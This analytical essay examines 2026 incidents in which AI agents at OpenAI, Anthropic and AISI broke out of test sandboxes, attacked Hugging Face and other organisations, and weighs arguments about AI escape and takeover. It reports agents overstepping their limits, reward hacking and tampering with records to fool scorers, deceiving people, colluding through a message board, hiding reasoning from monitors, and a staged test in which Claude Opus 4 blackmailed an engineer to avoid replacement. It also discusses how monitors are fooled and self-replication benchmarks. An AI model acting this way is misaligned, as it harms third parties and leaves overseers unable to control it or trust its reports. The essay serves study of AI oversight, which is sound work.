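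Anthropic's agents had much less to do to avoid notice, because nobody was looking. The company began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its security tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The first search missed another incident, from January, so it stayed hidden for about seven months. The organisations that the agents had broken into weren't watching closely either. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published its findings, and neither had detected the intrusion. The long delay in discovery doesn't show that the agents were very cunning, because most of it passed before anybody opened the files.

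AISI reacted fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team responsible began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour AISI had terminated every run and isolated the machines involved. But the agents had been trying to deceive people since 25 July, and those attempts did not set off an alarm because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test itself. AISI is now adding monitors that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

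Once people in these organisations looked, they could usually tell that something was wrong, which suggests that the agents' advantage came mainly from how much they did while people were busy elsewhere. But watching them properly is expensive. For their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, mostly to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the message board. That comes to around $300 a transcript, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

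Overseers use AI models too, so the third premise can't simply compare a machine with unaided people. Hugging Face, for example, used an AI model to analyse the attack on its systems. Schneier notes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the company had to use a Chinese model because OpenAI's and Anthropic's refused to help with hacking, even for defence. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten doubts how much the model contributed, pointing out that it explained some technical details after the agents had got what they came for and failed to identify who had sent them. Still, if models help overseers about as much as they help the agents under supervision, and overseers can trust the models they use, an agent could become far more capable than any human without surpassing the people and machines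 watching it.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or 1 in 23,501. Suppose that every future run carries the same risk, p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that a single run passes without incident is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one incident is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one incident |
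|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 23,501 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

An event with a 1 in 23,501 chance of happening in each run will happen once in 23,501 runs on average, but about 37 per cent of batches that size would contain no such event, and some would contain two or more.

Both assumptions are illustrative, and neither is true of Anthropic's tests. Four of the six runs used the same scenario and attacked the same company, so they were hardly independent. Counting three incidents instead of six runs halves the rate to 1 in 47,002 and lowers the chance of an incident in 23,501 runs from 63 to 39 per cent. Three incidents are also very few for estimating a rate. Even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000.

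The runs weren't equally exposed to the risk either. If only 1,000 (an invented figure) of the 141,006 runs had been open, the rate among those would have been 1 in 167. Some tasks are also much more likely than others to make an agent look for a workaround. OpenAI's exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

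An unremarkable system can appear to have outthought its operators simply because it makes many attempts. An agent that stumbles on an open connection once in thousands of attempts hasn't shown much insight, but the operators will remember the time it succeeded. Repetition could also help the operators, because every bad run leaves a record. If somebody at Anthropic had read January's record in January, the company might have checked the sandboxes before the later incidents. Laboratories mostly use machines to repeat the tests, but a person still has to decide what to do about the results.

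### The case for blaming the box

Many sceptics think the 2026 incidents are weak evidence of superior intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They instead expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even once AI is far more advanced, and think that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work.

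Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a distinction between capability and power, which is a system's ability to change the world around it. Power depends on permissions, money, equipment and the cooperation of others, as well as on skill. A chess program, however strong, can't unlock the door of the room it runs in. They therefore think people should concentrate on stopping gains in capability from turning into gains in power. If they are right, the third premise is about the wrong thing, since a system could reason far better than its operators and remain under their control because they had given it so few permissions and resources.

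The disclosures fit this distinction quite well, because in each case the operators had supplied part of the power that the agents later misused. AISI gave its agents internet access, Anthropic left it open by mistake, and OpenAI put a service with an internet connection within its agents' reach.

Some security specialists came to a similar view from their own experience. Schneier called OpenAI's case "a major security failure" that the company had turned into a publicity opportunity, and argued that many models could have done the same. He cited Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos's results at finding software flaws by surrounding a smaller, cheaper model with more sophisticated software. If a cheaper model could also have broken out of OpenAI's sandbox, the escape is better evidence of the sandbox's weakness than of the model's intelligence.

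Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with the security specialists that the incidents are "primarily a security story" and that OpenAI took inadequate precautions. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on how clever the agents were. A laboratory would probably have avoided the attack if it had kept its sandboxes away from any connected service, watched the tests live and stopped them at the first serious alert, none of which requires a new discovery.

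Poor containment may not be the whole explanation. Scientific American quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work on AI at Meta, as saying that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had been doing it for years. In his view, the difference was that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. AISI likewise says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

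In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took all of the unsanctioned actions, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs of the same exercise. The setting alone can't explain that difference. But the comparison is rough, because 44 runs across five models is a small sample and the results don't show whether those models lacked the skill to take such actions or just didn't try. No agent tried to break out of a sandbox, so the comparison doesn't cover that kind of escape.

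The two explanations are less opposed than they sound, because calling a sandbox badly built means that it was too weak for the agents inside, and the standard it must meet rises with each new model. If Schneier is right about cheaper models, that standard rises for everybody within months. A laboratory can secure its own tests, but somebody else can run a comparable agent in a weaker sandbox or without one.

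Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They describe controlling AI agents as an unsolved problem that requires more than applying thirty-year-old security methods to something new. They also say that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field, such as cybersecurity, while remaining weak elsewhere.

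The last correction matters for the third premise because it means an agent can gain the relevant skill long before it is better than people in general. The correction about precautions is just as damaging to the reassuring half of their original case. That half depends on people keeping capability separate from power, and in 2026 three careful organisations did not do so.

### Catching every failure

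The reply to the sceptics is that overseers have to stop every escape attempt. If they catch 99 of every 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 69 attempts is more likely than not to succeed. An AI that reasons better increases the risk because it will find more flaws to try.

OpenAI concludes that no single control should be considered fully reliable, and recommends overlapping, independent controls. In practice, controls share weaknesses. An administrator's password may unlock several of them, and an agent that gets into the monitoring system may be able to stop it from detecting what the agent does. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. That tool still raised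 the alert that led OpenAI to the agents.

However, agents also have to succeed repeatedly, because a break-in takes many steps and any of them might give the agent away. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. At those odds, overseers who respond to every alarm will stop most intrusions partway through, even when the agents are better hackers than they are. OpenAI's alarms did go off in June and early July, but the company lost this advantage because it treated each alarm as a smaller problem than it was.

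Those odds depend heavily on how well the agent hides. If each step has only a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of completing all 20 unnoticed rises from 12 to 82 per cent. General reasoning would help an agent hide in a way that narrower skill might not, because hiding from people requires predicting what they will look at and what they will dismiss. An agent that understood its overseers well could make an alarm look like a routine fault. OpenAI's staff took some of the alarms for something like routine faults even without such a disguise.

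Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". They put a lot of work into tampering with records of their own actions, but they did it to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Cotra thinks they could easily have targeted human investigators instead, and worries that later agents will cover their tracks better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

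Kapoor and Narayanan find the same clumsiness reassuring. It supports what they call the continuity hypothesis, which here means that misbehaving agents became widely known while they were still bad at hiding and far from able to do serious harm. This gives companies and governments time to react, and the reaction to these incidents has been fierce.

Both readings are based only on the cases that somebody noticed. Nobody would know about agents that hid well, so the known agents would look clumsy whether or not such agents existed. The public record seems incomplete even for agents that didn't hide well. Kapoor and Narayanan mention several other episodes involving OpenAI's agents that emerged in the weeks before they wrote, including one in which agents communicated through an old wiki site. According to the weekly newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, that episode came before the Hugging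 Face attack, and OpenAI had decided not to disclose it. METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones and to be able to run the models involved.

The limited damage is also weak evidence about what a better reasoner would do. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by it, and compares this to deciding that a hurricane won't be so bad because the first cloud brought only light rain. The comparison works if later incidents will be worse than the early ones. People know from weather records that hurricanes get stronger towards the centre. AI models are getting more capable, but the damage an incident does also depends on how fast the overseers improve, and there is no comparable record for that.

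In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander had conceded most of the sceptics' points. He listed as mitigating factors that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, and that some experts thought the company had botched the test environment. He still saw the AI as misaligned. A perfect sandbox would have contained the agents without changing what they tried to do. Alexander goes on to ask what a smarter version would have done to avoid being found out.

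The main remaining disagreement is whether control can keep up. According to Axios, laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't band together and escape from their tests. Schneier thinks it is futile to restrict who can use capable models, and would put the effort into defending everybody else's systems. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies invest in it and the law makes them liable for what their agents do. Helen Toner argues for giving laboratories enough time to meet safety standards. This would also help, since most of the measures missing in 2026 were ones that a laboratory could have put in place if it had slowed down.

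Kapoor and Narayanan would also spend any additional money on controlling agents before alignment, which means making agents less inclined to misbehave. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, concluded its agents' attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

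## What part goals play

An agent escapes a weak sandbox only if it tries to leave. The first premise of the escape argument is that the system has a goal its operators' oversight obstructs, which gives it a reason to try. OpenAI's agents did try, and OpenAI blames their alignment as much as its own security. But they were trying to pass a test, and it isn't obvious that such an ordinary goal satisfies the premise.

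### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot whose only purpose was to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself.

A robot that aims to win games chooses whatever actions lead to more wins. That gives it a reason to stay on, because it can't win while it is off, and to get more computing power, which would let it look further ahead. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its aim to drawing games, because it would then win fewer. Nobody programmed these further aims into it. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

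Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in his 2014 book. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system need not have wise or kind aims. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some aims would help with almost any final goal, and he added keeping one's goals unchanged and thinking better to those aims. People could therefore predict that a superintelligence would want computing power and would not want them to interfere, even without knowing its final goal.

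However, an aim can be useful without being worth pursuing. An agent that can finish its work in ten minutes gains almost nothing from a second computer. The goal can also include limits. If the robot's goal is to win games at a club that closes at six, and to obey the club's rules, disabling the off switch doesn't help it. Omohundro's "unless" allows for such limits. It is harder to determine whether developers can reliably build them into a trained model.

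### Freedom, a use for freedom, or a job to finish

An agent might leave its sandbox for quite different reasons. In the invented examples below, all three agents work for a museum.

| What drives the agent | Example | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It wants freedom | An agent that answers visitors' questions moves to a rented server, where it has nothing to do and nobody supervises it. | It stays away. |
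| It wants something that freedom would help with | An agent that buys paintings learns that the staff plan to replace it with one that sells them. It copies itself elsewhere so that it can go on buying. | It keeps buying, and resists anyone who tries to stop it. |
| It persists at an assigned task past the limits | An agent has to name a painting's previous owner using only the museum's archive. The name isn't there, so it breaks into an auction house's records. | It reports the name and stops. |

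Here, a system "wants" an outcome only in the sense that it chooses actions that bring that outcome about. According to the instrumental argument, such a system might try to escape oversight because doing so would help it achieve some other goal. The system doesn't have to value freedom for its own sake, as talk of AI "breaking free" suggests.

The buyer and the researcher are harder to tell apart, because both break a rule for the sake of something else. They differ mainly in how long their goals last. The museum could stop the researcher by giving it the name or cancelling the request, whereas the buyer left because it expected the museum to cancel its work.

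### From a flag to a phone number

Mythos 5's attempt to publish a malicious package is a small example of Omohundro's reasoning. Its task was to retrieve a flag. It decided it needed to publish a package, which required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. All failed, and it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number.

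Nobody had given the agent an interest in money. It developed one because money would help with its task, and dropped it when it found another way. Anthropic reported seeing no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal in any of the company's July cases, which fits the museum's researcher much better than its buyer.

AISI reached a similar view of the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer. It called the deception a by-product of pursuing the task, and said this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation.

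OpenAI named four patterns behind its own incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In OpenAI's best-known example, from about ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

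Persistence made the agents' shortcuts more ambitious. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI had trained the main research model to be highly persistent. The model's agents rarely gave up, even on the unsolved tasks that dominated the message board.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face meant to cheat on their test, but most of them already had a way to produce the answers. Hugging Face concluded, in a passage that the security company ZeroPath quotes, that the agents saw the whole intrusion as a way to cheat. Early accounts such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said they broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and for about 60 this was the main motive. For roughly 30,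 the main motive was finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and the two motives are often hard to separate.

The same labels also record behavior closer to what Omohundro described. Two-thirds of the agents showed a broader interest in obtaining login details or shared infrastructure, and 44 were exploring in case they found something useful. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped considering their own task and were collecting access and information for the group. An agent that gathers passwords because they will probably be useful is acquiring resources much as the instrumental argument predicts, even if it is only doing so for a test.

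### Agents that ended their own runs

There is much less sign of self-preservation. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to crash its own practice program or finish early, which would probably ruin its chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that hesitated to stop because it had a lot of its working budget left, but agreed after reasoning that its own chances were already close to nil. Another agent volunteered, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but gave in when a peer told it to honour the commitment. A third cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

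These agents seem to have valued survival only for what it still let them achieve. That is consistent with Bostrom's argument that an agent will give up survival when it no longer serves its goal. But the argument doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own score to improve another's. An agent that does this must have adopted the group's goal.

According to OpenAI, one agent had held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. When another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was unavailable. If so, the group's common purpose came from training in teamwork, and the group could start accumulating power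 without any agent having power as a goal.

The agents also did little to resist when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Most had already stopped running by then, and some of the others took the errors for a temporary fault and waited for the service to come back.

More direct evidence of self-preservation comes from a staged test of an older model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, published in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. From them it learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs even when it read that the replacement shared its values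 and was more capable.

Anthropic had designed the scene so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly tended to plead its case, for example by emailing the people in charge. In other fictional scenarios, it occasionally tried to copy its weights to an outside server, typically when it faced retraining for a clearly harmful purpose.

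Opus 4 therefore behaved somewhat like the museum's buyer, in that it acted against its operators to keep its place. But the test severely limited the model's options, and the instructions drew attention to its goals, so the 84 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The 2026 cases involved real systems and real victims, but that motive seems to have been missing.

### Agents that declined

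Not all of the agents that found OpenAI's message board joined the attack. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and left. Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it should write politely to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. These agents held back from something that Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, although they did so in the middle of a much larger attack.

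Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, but concluded "We should continue" because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

No agent alerted a human. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Operators could easily give agents a way to raise the alarm, but these agents didn't look for one, so it's hard to know how many would use it.

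Anthropic's three models also reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, and in two of its four runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped, although it had already broken in.

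Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the research model was the newest of the three, but it warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Newer models have not consistently behaved better, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and was responsible for almost all the misconduct that AISI found.

The set-up may matter as much as the model. OpenAI's hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure came from product instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and refers in one place to ChatGPT's set-up and in another to that of its coding product, Codex. Still, a change of that size is hard to explain if the model has a firm aim of its own, unless it was behaving well only to avoid notice.

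How operators phrase a limit also matters. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident with a note from the operators forbidding access, the model stayed out every time. OpenAI's agents also had an explicit limit, since their instructions said they would fail if they used any flaw except the specified one. But they seem to have treated this as information about the scoring, and they tried to fool the scorer. Telling an agent that it will lose marks for breaking a rule may teach it to hide the violation, especially if training has taught it to care about marks.

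### The same argument with a smaller goal

One reading of all this is that Omohundro was right and the agents' goal happened to be mundane. They acquired access, information and help to get around an obstacle to that goal. Part of the obstacle was a kind of oversight, an imagined check on their records that they tried to fool. On this reading, the first premise holds for any goal an agent pursues hard enough, even one that isn't strange or hostile, and an agent with a bigger goal and more ability would do more of the same.

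The other reading is that OpenAI accidentally taught its models to behave this way and can teach them not to. For example, one agent in training had to put a particular time stamp on a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator control of the machine and changed the time. The training process counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

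*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives smaller examples from the training of OpenAI models. In one, a program kept running out of time. The model noticed that the tests checked only what the program returned, and decided to have the program report success without doing the work. Models also try to cheat outside training. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently assess its abilities.

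Developers could teach this without meaning to through a simple scoring rule. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent that correctly reports that its task is impossible gets nothing. If a forbidden route has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pass and carries no penalty, taking it earns 0.05 points on average, so training will favour it. Giving 0.1 points for stopping would reverse that. But an agent with a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard task honestly would then also score better by stopping, and developers would lose the persistence that makes agents useful.

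OpenAI now plans to reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to grade how they complete a task as well as whether they do. This is sensible, but the graders have to know which tasks are broken. According to Wijk and colleagues, the designers of OpenAI's exercise estimated that agents can't exploit 30 to 40 per cent of its programs through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks, but there were only 198 that no OpenAI model had passed. If the estimate is right, models had passed about 70 tasks that couldn't be completed as specified, in ways nobody intended.

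Agents also need a working way to quit, which an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 didn't have. It repeatedly tried to quit, which doesn't fit well with the idea that agents always hold on to their goals.

The training explanation comes mostly from OpenAI, because its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. It is plausible, but one faulty training run can't account for everything. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, with different later training, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of OpenAI's package service. A faulty run at OpenAI also can't explain what Anthropic's models did.

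### What happened after the corrections

The two readings disagree more about what will happen in the future than about what happened in July. If developers can counteract the drives, better training should keep agents within their limits even as they become more capable. But if developers can correct only the misconduct they recognise, more capable agents will find kinds that the graders miss.

Some encouraging evidence came from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the incident. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that the model was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task.

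However, Transformer, a publication that covers AI, pointed out that the model is very good at recognising tests, so it might behave well only when it thinks somebody is evaluating it. OpenAI also found the model much harder to monitor than earlier ones, and able to manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Fewer flags could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less, or that monitors are less likely to catch it. Even if the improvement is real, halving the rate of misconduct doesn't help much if operators run twice as many agents.

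The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the model's planned October release after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

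Neither fault shows that GPT-6.1 Astra wanted to be free, or that it had any goal beyond the tasks people gave it. The museum's researcher also exceeds instructions without asking. OpenAI caught the problem before release and gave up a product because of it, which supports the view that developers can manage such faults. But OpenAI had identified the behaviour in August and begun training against it, and the behaviour was still serious enough in September to stop a release.

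## From reaching the internet to running unsupervised

The fifth premise of the escape argument is that nobody can recall a system once it is on the internet. OpenAI's agents got online repeatedly between May and July 2026, attacked another company and took control of part of OpenAI's own network. As far as the public record shows, they still stopped working when OpenAI stopped the tests, because their models ran on OpenAI's computers.

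### Online, but on the operators' computers

An agent with internet access can do a great deal of harm elsewhere while its model's weights remain on hardware that its operators control. The model has to run each time the agent decides what to do next, so if the operators stop the model, the agent can make no further decisions, however many outside machines it has broken into.

An agent can leave behind software that keeps running after the agent has stopped. One of Anthropic's models, for example, installed a remote-control program on a stranger's system. But such a program only carries out instructions, so it does nothing new without a model to send them. A later agent might still use what an earlier one left behind, so operators have to remove it as well as shut down the agent. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled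 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages.

Shutting the agents down also took time. The alert that led OpenAI to them came at 12:03 (UTC) on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator control of the research cluster. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on the research model's family. They then found one more, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't suggest that this version had done anything wrong, but an operator can't stop a model it has lost track of. The company is now building tools to find and halt tests anywhere in its systems by the type of agent or task.

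### What a system would need to stay out of reach

To keep running after its operators decided to stop it, a system would need a copy of its weights and hardware that could run them. It would also need money or access to resources someone else was paying for, and it would have to go unnoticed by anyone who could shut it down. The 2026 incidents provide much more evidence about some of these requirements than others.

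| Requirement | What the public accounts of real incidents show |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights outside the operators' control | No account reports one. OpenAI's reports don't address the question. |
| Hardware that can run the copy | Agents took over other organisations' machines for a time. No account shows an agent running its own model on them. |
| Money | Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting some during an Anthropic test, and all of them failed. |
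| Staying unnoticed | Agents went unnoticed for weeks or months, but on their operators' own hardware and mostly because nobody was looking. |

Meeting one requirement can make another harder. The most capable models need many specialised processors, and somebody owns those processors, pays for their electricity and can turn them off. A copy that escaped its operators would therefore depend on new ones, who might not know they were hosting it. The fifth premise holds only if these people remain unaware of the copy or are unable to remove it.

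The first requirement disappears if a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them and the developer can no longer recall every copy. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those of its research model. Securing one laboratory's weights will then do less to prevent an agent that capable from running unsupervised. Prevention will depend more on the owners of hardware, many of whom have never thought of themselves as overseeing an AI.

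### Whether any weights left in 2026

Anthropic wrote that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the company ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If those systems include the ones that store the weights, that separation is a better reason for confidence than anything the models said about their intentions. But this is Anthropic's own account, written before it found the fourth incident. METR's investigation could provide an outside check.

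OpenAI has not given a similar answer. Its first notice, August summary and technical report describe what it did with the research model's weights afterwards, but not whether an agent had copied them. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It moved the saved versions of the model's family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A company might take these steps after a theft, but it might equally take them to prevent one or to make sure that no researcher restarted the model.

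The omission is noticeable because OpenAI does rule out other kinds of damage, such as any effect on customers' data. Wijk and colleagues did not supply the missing information either, because their investigation stopped six days before the agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's own network.

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, or even having copied their own weights out. He doubts that either happened, "because we'd see the fires from space by now".

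Patel is right about what the evidence leaves open, but the reason for doubting that the agents took the weights is weaker, because it assumes that a copy would do something conspicuous. A copy of a model that had been trying to pass a test might have nothing to do once the test was over. A better reason for doubt is that taking the weights would not have helped the agents pass. Also, the cluster they controlled supported the virtual computers where models' commands ran, and OpenAI may well have kept the weights elsewhere. OpenAI could settle much of this by saying what it checked and found.

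### Scores on self-replication tests

Researchers have separately tested whether models have the skills to copy and run themselves. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups covering four abilities: getting resources, copying weights out, running them on other computers and keeping them running for a long time. *RepliBench* (2025), the accompanying paper, reported that none of the five leading models tested was a credible threat. The models succeeded on many of the parts, including copying weights with only simple protection, but had trouble with the identity checks many businesses require of customers and with setting up anything that would last.

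More recent scores are much higher. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, found that success rates on a simplified form of self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate. These results are about a year old, and the models in the 2026 incidents were newer than the ones AISI had tested.

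AISI designed RepliBench to test the components of replication, not the whole process from start to finish, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that a model would escape six times in ten. A model could pass most of the components and still fail at the whole process every time because it couldn't manage one that was indispensable. The tests also ran in a sandbox and, wherever possible, used simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. There was no owner of a hijacked machine who might notice that it had slowed down.

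AISI acknowledges this limit. It argues that a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, so low scores are reassuring, but high scores don't show that a model can replicate. As models improve, the tests therefore provide much less evidence of safety, but still don't provide good evidence of danger.

Palisade Research, a security research laboratory, came closer to testing the whole process by measuring how often an agent could get a working copy of a model onto another computer in a test environment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year.

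According to the website Live in the Future, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best result, 81 per cent, when installing the weights of Qwen, an openly published model, although the headline suggests that the agents were copying themselves. Models that did copy their own weights succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, and those were open models too. The test therefore shows that agents can get some model running on another machine, which is worrying. But it never involved Claude's own weights, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can obtain weights that its developer is guarding.

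### METR's test of means, motive and opportunity

An agent could also run unsupervised without leaving its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether agents used inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

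METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were considerably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

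The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and METR judged that monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read this reasoning would probably have a similar advantage over them.

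METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a sizable deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The events at OpenAI four months later are broadly consistent with this. The agents on the message board weren't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started each of them, though it didn't know what they were doing together. They survived the limited repairs of early July but not the full response two weeks later. They had hardly tried to survive that response, so the outcome doesn't show what a group determined to keep running could withstand.

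METR openly acknowledges the limits of its method. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not have been told if a fifth had left. Participants could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the companies, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements.

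Later work shows how hard it is to get both access and openness. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for its November study of Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the key evidence.

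### How quickly the finding may go out of date

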